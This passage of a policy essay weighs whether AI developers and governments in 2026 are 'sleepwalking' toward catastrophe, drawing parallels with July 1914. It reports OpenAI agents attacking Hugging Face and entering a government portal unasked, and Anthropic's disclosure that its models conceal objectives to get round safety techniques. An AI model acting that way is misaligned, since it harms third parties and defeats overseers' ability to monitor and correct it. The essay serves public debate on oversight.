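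Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he gained nothing by making its technology sound powerful. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He bases his charge that neither company acts responsibly on the race itself and on his expectation that companies under pressure will "skip steps in the oversight process".

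Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. He has also used the critics' own word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, called it "reckless" to build the technology too fast and said that the industry must slow down. He gave two reasons:

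- Since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
- In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

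Anthropic repeated the warning in its share prospectus in October, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company shared this concern. The Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages in the rocket company SpaceX's prospectus. The length proves little, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who follows the AI companies, even finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played the danger down. But Anthropic's leaders signed the document, so they can hardly claim later that they had not noticed the risk.

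Some people think the warnings are advertising. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, lists this as one reading of Amodei's September essay, which came out weeks before the prospectus. If the developers don't believe their own warnings, they are misleading people, not sleepwalking or being reckless about extinction. Coxon denies that the fear is "a marketing stunt", and his lost shares make him believable. Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan would also be an odd way to sell it. The advertising theory is harder to dismiss for Amodei, who had a company to take public, though he had been warning about these dangers for years.

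### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reasoning goes back to the company's account of why it exists. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". The argument runs as follows:

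1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever Anthropic does.
2. The companies at the front will influence how safe it is.
3. If the companies that care most about safety stop, those that care less will take their place.
4. So a company that cares about safety should stay at the front, and should not stop alone.

This argument is much more careful than any that survives from Berlin in July 1914, but its first step resembles Moltke's belief that war was coming anyway, which his own actions helped to make true. Anthropic has a similar problem, as its chief executive partly admits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's race draws others into racing too. But AI would probably keep advancing without Anthropic, which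 is one of several companies, whereas Austria-Hungary would probably not have gone to war without Germany's support.

Amodei has some evidence for the second step. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The clearest public example came in September, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

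The February decision is most open to criticism at the third step. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, which carries a Reuters report, says the company also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model. So it could delay alone after all. But a pause that lasted until the safeguards were good enough might take years, and Anthropic's argument about competitors is much stronger against a pause of that length.

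The February decision and the bet behind it make Anthropic reckless in the plain sense of noticing a risk and going ahead. Criminal lawyers usually add that the risk must be unjustified. A surgeon who operates knowing that one patient in ten will die is not reckless if the patients would die sooner without the operation. Anthropic defends its risk in the same way, by claiming that the world is safer with it in the race than without it.

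Coxon's best point is about consent. He calls joining the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. Even if Anthropic has the odds right, it has weighed them on behalf of billions of people who had no say, whereas a surgeon asks the patient. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that society "must have a say" and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate.

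Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the pledge the company dropped, which tied a pause to the state of its safeguards. Outside evaluators could at least inspect those safeguards, whereas the new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe.

### Russian roulette and sleepwalking

Stuart Russell compares AI development to Russian roulette, whose players know the risk they are taking. The "sleepwalking" metaphor hides that knowledge. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives odds of about 17 per cent, which is within Amodei's range. Russell was addressing governments, and Bove reports him saying that letting private companies play the game with every human being was a "total dereliction of duty". The comparison lets him blame both the companies and the governments that allow them to play.

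Russian roulette explains less well why the players don't stop, because a man playing it can put the gun down. In the same interview Russell said he believes that each of the leading chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would throw the executive out.

Russell may be too kind to Anthropic in his account of the trap. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets the founders run the company more or less indefinitely. Investors can lower the share price by selling, but would find it hard to dismiss Amodei for slowing down.

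Amodei rejects the image for another reason. He writes that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. People wrongly imagine that chance as fixed, he argues, as if building AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

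Amodei's view is consistent with his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent only if he expects some people to choose badly. Some may well do so, since many companies and governments are making the choices. But this makes his defence awkward, because if the odds depend on what developers do, each developer is more responsible for the result than a gambler is for a throw of the dice.

### Stopping after a fright

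OpenAI paused part of its work on new models in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The closest parallel in 1914 is Bethmann Hollweg's attempt to get Austria-Hungary to halt at Belgrade after he learned that Britain would fight. In both cases, people had accepted a risk in the abstract and changed course when an event made it vivid. OpenAI was luckier, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

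Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's delay in November, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests instead that the company was worried about the model. Amodei also said that the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. It is hard to know how serious these were, but without the delay Anthropic would presumably have begun training its next model with many of them unfixed.

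The delay weakens a simple charge of recklessness, though other things Anthropic did that autumn support it. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors, but the company has adopted a 14-day wait. He says it may lengthen the period, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic had allowed to assess its models, reported in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, a pace that a 14-day wait would do little to slow.

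### Governments

On the day Coxon resigned, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". He did not deny that AI is dangerous, but he ranked that danger below losing to China. President Trump also refused to slow down, saying, in Alberto's account, that "whoever wins AI wins".

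Later that month the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and published a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with leading AI companies. These precautions are evidence that the administration has noticed a risk. Since it still refuses to slow down, the charge of recklessness fits it better than negligence or sleepwalking. Its officials could answer that they think the danger is small, but the Kaiser thought the same about Russia on 5 July 1914, after he had raised the danger himself.

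Bessent's reasoning depends on a guess about China, which the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay seems to support. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. But Amodei's plan was one-sided. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains that he wanted a slowdown that would not let China overtake the United States, along with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's rejection of that plan is weak evidence about whether it would accept a slowdown that bound both sides equally. Leaders in 1914 made the same kind of guess about what their rivals would never do, and they seldom tested it.

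Some politicians disagree with the administration. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. Some states have considered laws to require independent audits. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat such proposals in Massachusetts and elsewhere. "Sleepwalking" is the wrong word for lawmakers who see a danger and for companies that lobby against their bills.

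Legislatures are better described as slow than as sleepwalking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei compares them with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Treebeard is awake but can't hurry. A legislature can speed up its procedures, however, so slowness will not excuse it indefinitely.

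### The public and the shareholders

Niall Ferguson's poll figures already cast doubt on the idea that the American public is asleep. Since then, Coxon's post has drawn more than 125 million views, according to Mint. That figure doesn't measure how many people read the post or understood its argument, but few political warnings spread so widely.

Negligence is also the wrong charge for most people, because it applies to someone whose job was to notice. An ordinary citizen has no such job and very little power over what Anthropic trains next. Coxon's former colleagues told him that Anthropic and its competitors will "decide the fate of humanity" in the next year or two. If they are right, sleepwalking is a poor description of the rest of the public, because those companies' decisions are carrying them along.

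Shareholders are a special case, because Anthropic warned them in writing. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that its systems' abilities could outpace safety. Investors bought the shares, which began trading in November in a record-breaking debut. The shares dipped below the issue price of $83, then stood at about $101 on the day Amodei announced the delay. An investor who skipped the 93 pages was negligent in the strict sense, and one who read them was reckless or thought the warnings exaggerated. Either way, he would see his own risk as losing what he paid for the shares, while the risk described in the prospectus falls on everybody.

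### Where the image does fit

Clark's sense of sleepwalking, being alert to rivals but blind to the horror one is about to cause, suits the developers better than the everyday sense does. They watch each other constantly, and Coxon complained that fear of OpenAI and of China served as a reason to go faster. They also have trouble picturing the result. In January Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). People can believe for years that a risk is above 10 per cent without changing what they do at work.

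Coxon said that many at OpenAI had not internalized the stakes, and Pachocki used the same verb, saying that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes" them. This failure closely resembles the blindness that Clark found in the *Figaro* journalist who praised French weapons and surgeons. Amodei does a little better. His essays also begin with medical marvels, but he goes on to say that the same power can do great harm.

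AI developers have a better excuse than the generals of 1914 for failing to picture the outcome. The generals could study the battlefields of Manchuria and read Bloch's six volumes. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so all pictures of the outcome are guesses, from Ball's self-sufficient agents to Amodei's hijacked internet. This excuses developers for being vague about how a disaster would happen, but not for failing to picture the outcome if they have already said it might be extinction.

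The everyday sense of sleepwalking does fit developers who don't know what their own systems are doing, whereas the Tsar and the Kaiser knew where their armies were in 1914. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It also learned only weeks afterwards that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal.

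Anthropic expects this problem to get worse. It says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so it could lose sight of its own operations. It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". Such a company could walk into danger without noticing, but Anthropic knows this and has told its shareholders. When Clark said that nobody would blame his brother for what he did asleep, he was talking about a small boy. An adult who knows he sleepwalks is responsible if he leaves his front door unlocked beside a busy road.

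### Is there anything to wake up to?

Anyone who says we are sleepwalking into an AI catastrophe assumes that a catastrophe lies ahead. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of the methods behind today's AI, doubts this. He says that large language models, on which companies such as Anthropic have built their businesses, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the extinction Hubinger describes will not come from the systems Anthropic is building, and the charges of recklessness and sleepwalking are both mistaken.

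LeCun disagrees with Hubinger and Coxon about what future systems will be able to do, but they also say that current models cannot cause extinction. His doubt does not extend to smaller dangers, and OpenAI's agents did break into another company. Progress in 2026 is also a reason to be cautious about relying on his view. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. That does not show that such a system would want power or be able to take it.

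Another objection is that leaders in 1914 had much less time to act. That summer an ultimatum expired after forty-eight hours, and under the generals' timetables each lost day put an army at a disadvantage. AI developers face no deadlines that strict. Anthropic put off a training run for at least six weeks and remained one of the leading companies. Grey had about ten days, while people who want to slow AI down have months to argue and vote.

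Recursive self-improvement might change this. If a model can build a better successor within weeks, a company that waits may fall permanently behind, and its leaders will begin to argue, as Moltke did in 1914, that any delay would be disastrous. This is the best argument for agreeing on waiting periods now, while a delay would still do a company little harm.

There was also more secrecy in 1914. Ministers in Vienna went on holiday to look harmless while they planned a war, and the other capitals heard of the Kaiser's promise only as rumour. Today the chief executive of a leading AI developer publishes his fears on his own website. Coxon says that executives speak more mildly to the press than in private, so some of what they know remains hidden, but most of the warnings are public.

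In 1914, nobody expected the war to be equally bad for everyone, and Germany's leaders hoped to gain from it. No company or country gains if developers lose control of a superintelligence, which ought to make agreement easier than it was then. Bessent's remark suggests why it hasn't been easier. He thinks of AI as a contest that somebody wins, and as long as each government expects to keep control of its own systems, it will worry more about its rivals than about the shared danger.

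### Waking, binding and agreeing

If people are asleep, the remedy is to wake them. Coxon's post was about as good a test of this as there could be. It reached a huge audience, and within days Amodei published his essay and Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but Trump still refused. Casar summed up the limits of publicity on the night Amodei's second essay appeared: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Publicity probably helps most before an election or a vote. It does little to sway people who already know the risk and are taking it.

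People who knowingly take risks with others' lives need rules. In his November essay Amodei proposed a law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes them:

1. Companies must assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine it, and the government can block a model it judges unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the access that employees have.
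4. A new model may not help to build more advanced ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Sanders and Casar think this is too weak. "When you are racing towards a cliff," Sanders said of their own bill, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal." Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks AI could still speed up dramatically under Amodei's rules. Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported, which they backed in October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now promises to make the kind of law he describes one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. He suggests testing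 this by writing Amodei's bill and seeing whether the company backs it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, have a deeper objection. They argue that rules for judging models one at a time require somebody to know which models are dangerous, and that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". A ban on all models above a certain level of ability avoids some of this difficulty, though somebody still has to measure the ability. Punishing the reckless is not enough when regulators can't tell which models are dangerous.

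If the trouble is that nobody dares to stop first, as Russell believes, rivals have to agree to stop together. The AI Futures Project recommends this in a plan described in Axios' *First look*. The United States and China would accept a "verified slowdown", companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly, and superintelligence would not arrive before 2040. The companies would publish nearly everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, admits that governments will probably not listen.

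Amodei wants agreement too, first among companies in democratic countries and then with China. He warns that the companies would need government help, because the law makes some forms of cooperation between competitors difficult. He strongly emphasizes having evaluators inside each company, like the supervisors who work inside banks, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it.

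An agreement of this kind would remove the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge. A company that can verify its competitors have stopped no longer needs a lead over them to stop too. Grey's proposal for a conference in July 1914 offered governments a similar way to step back together. It failed because Vienna had already decided on war and Berlin would not press it to wait. Altman and Amodei say publicly that they want to slow down, so the American companies, at least, have begun from a better position than Vienna and Berlin did. The two governments, however, have agreed only to tell each other about accidents.
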